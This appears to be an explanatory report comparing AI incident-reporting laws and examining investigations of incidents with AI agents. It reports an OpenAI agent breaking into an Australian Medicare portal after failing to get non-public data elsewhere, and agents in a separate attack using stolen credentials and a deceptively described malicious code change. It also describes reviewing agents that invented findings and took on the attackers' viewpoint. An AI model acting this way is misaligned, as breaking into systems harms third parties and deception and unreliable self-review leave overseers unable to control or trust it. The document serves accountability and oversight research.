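| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for a first report | Is a cause required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 (high-risk systems) | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Deployers must inform the provider and authorities immediately | No, these articles cover logs and notification |
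| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Little practical effect before the same dates | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider must investigate after it reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most capable general-purpose models) | In force | Without undue delay | Not expressly |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | In use, but voluntary | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, signatories promise a root-cause analysis |
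| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No |

The EU's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, do the most to preserve evidence. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that this directly improves the evidence available to a grey-box investigator. But Article 12 doesn't specifically mention the assembled context, so a company might comply without keeping the text that the model received.

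Companies do not have to meet these requirements yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Article 73 requires providers to report once they establish a causal link between their system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider can establish this link before it finds the root cause. For example, it could know that its hiring tool rejected qualified applicants but not whether the fault was in the label, the threshold or the training data. The provider can send an incomplete report first, but must then investigate without delay and take corrective action.

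Article 73 also protects evidence. A provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The rule covers investigations, so it is less clear whether it covers an emergency rollback, which can destroy the same evidence.

Since August 2025, Article 55 has applied to general-purpose models that the Act classes as having "systemic risk". Their providers must document serious incidents and report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office. Providers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its signatories must also include a root-cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs, including failures of safeguards.

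The American laws cover developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. A report under SB 53 must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and a short description. Most qualifying events involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a break-in that exposes only internal file names would probably not count. The RAISE Act has a shorter deadline, and its starting date appears in Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws require a description of the event rather than an explanation of it, so a developer could comply with either without learning why its model failed.

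### The Medicare portal breach

An Australian case shows what can happen without a deadline. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine for an internal evaluation broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent had first failed to get non-public data from another health agency, and it retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal.

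OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days from breach to notification. For the first 54, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done, and it found out only through a review of what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then took OpenAI 30 days to notify the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts".

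The notification then moved slowly through the government, and a legal deadline for OpenAI would not have fixed that delay. OpenAI had sent the notification to a public address for security tips, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it often received hoaxes.

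The delay left a serious weakness open. OpenAI explained in its email that the agent could run commands on the server without an account or password, so another intruder might have done the same. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that the network had been compromised more broadly, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

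Late notification also makes OpenAI's account harder to check. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and said the agent had created a small test file on the server. The agency needs its own records from June to verify this independently. If it deleted server logs after 60 days, for example, the June logs would have been gone before OpenAI's email arrived. Government systems had not detected the breach, so nobody had a reason to preserve the logs sooner.

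A reporting deadline would have eliminated only part of the 84 days, because such deadlines generally start when a company becomes aware of an incident. OpenAI would have had to notify the agency by 26 August if the deadline had been 15 days after it discovered the breach, or by 14 August if it had been 72 hours. Shortening the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach would have required better monitoring of its agents.

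The harm appears to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". The portal held aggregate statistics, and the agent's visits to three other government sites appeared to be normal. If medical records had been stolen, the same delay would have deprived patients of weeks in which they could have protected themselves.

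On 16 September, OpenAI released a policy for publishing reports of model misalignment, along with six reports, none of which appeared to mention the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware explains that incidents affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Delaying publication can protect a victim whose system is still vulnerable, but that doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim.

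On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. One is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* overstates this by describing mandatory reporting as one of the measures adopted. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) confirms that the review creates no new duty and sets no starting date. For now, companies decide whether to disclose such incidents, although OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament that they would welcome a legal requirement.

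The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings. Outsiders know what the government plans to change but can't check whether those changes address the causes.

### What OpenAI allowed outside investigators to see

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much outsiders can learn when a company invites them in. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

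OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions. They covered the models and instructions involved, the sequence of actions, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

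The day before the agreement, METR had published a proposal for independent investigations of the most serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access it called for, which the team got only in part:

| Access METR called for | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack |
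| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning traces, and more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None; training was out of scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data, to test their effect (helpful for deeper investigations) | None; training was out of scope |

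In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's terms, the team had roughly grey-box access but could not replay the main model. It could reconstruct what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down, but could not test whether rewards in training had caused the behaviour.

The second and third visits made a large difference. The team first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team noted that its data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for use of the message board. It had already shared some of these. The team traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that posted them and estimated that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. An outside team can use this kind of check to find out whether a company's selection has left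 out important evidence.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except a high-level description of the scope and terms. For example, the team's private report quoted more than 100 passages from reasoning traces, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and the team paraphrased some of the others. The public report begins with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. This statement helps readers, who cannot see what was removed.

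The AI agents that read most of the transcripts for the team ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewing agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under a harmless description, and the reviewing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive.

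Wijk and colleagues did not catch their agents lying, but could not rule it out. Using another company's model as the reviewer would have reduced the risk that it shared the attackers' tendencies, although it could have made mistakes of its own. With more time, people could have checked more of the work.

### Should access be compulsory?

METR wants independent researchers to lead investigations of the worst incidents, or at least review them in depth. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 candidates, all cases at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower one.

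Critics of the OpenAI arrangement want a neutral body that can compel access and controls its own report, like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents. They object mainly that a company can choose the questions, edit the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* (2026), from an advocacy newsletter, makes a similar comparison with nuclear power, where the regulator can inspect working plants and see proprietary information.

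The investigators' account supports part of this objection. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator who did not need another invitation would not have faced that trade-off.

Companies also have legitimate reasons to restrict access. Transcripts can contain personal data, trade secrets or working attacks on other organisations' systems. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that the evidence and the parties may be in different countries, so a court order in one may not apply to a server in another. Each copy of the evidence can also be stolen, and attackers target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed two attempts by outsiders to access its systems earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole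 a key for using public AI models, though METR believes they accessed no sensitive information.

These are stronger arguments against handing over copies than against letting investigators examine the evidence on site. At OpenAI, the outside team worked on the company's premises, which limits what can leak. If even that is too risky, investigators can send their code to the company and receive only the results, as the journalists did in Amsterdam.

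Compulsory access may lead companies to keep fewer records or discourage staff from writing down their doubts, because they expect investigators to read everything. Australia's review also recommended considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent certain harms. The possibility of prosecution might encourage better safeguards, but it could also make record-keeping worse and employees less willing to talk. Minimum logging requirements would address the loss of records. Air-accident investigation offers a precedent for addressing employees' reluctance to talk, because it aims to prevent future accidents and leaves blame to the courts.

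Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can already evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so and compel access to it. But these powers are meant for checking compliance and investigating systemic risks, so they do not guarantee an independent root-cause analysis after each serious incident.

In the Hugging Face case, the most valuable additional power would be access to the main model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the attack and reported that even its own researchers could not use it. That is a sensible way to contain a dangerous system, but it prevents anyone from rerunning the incident with the unsolvable tasks removed.
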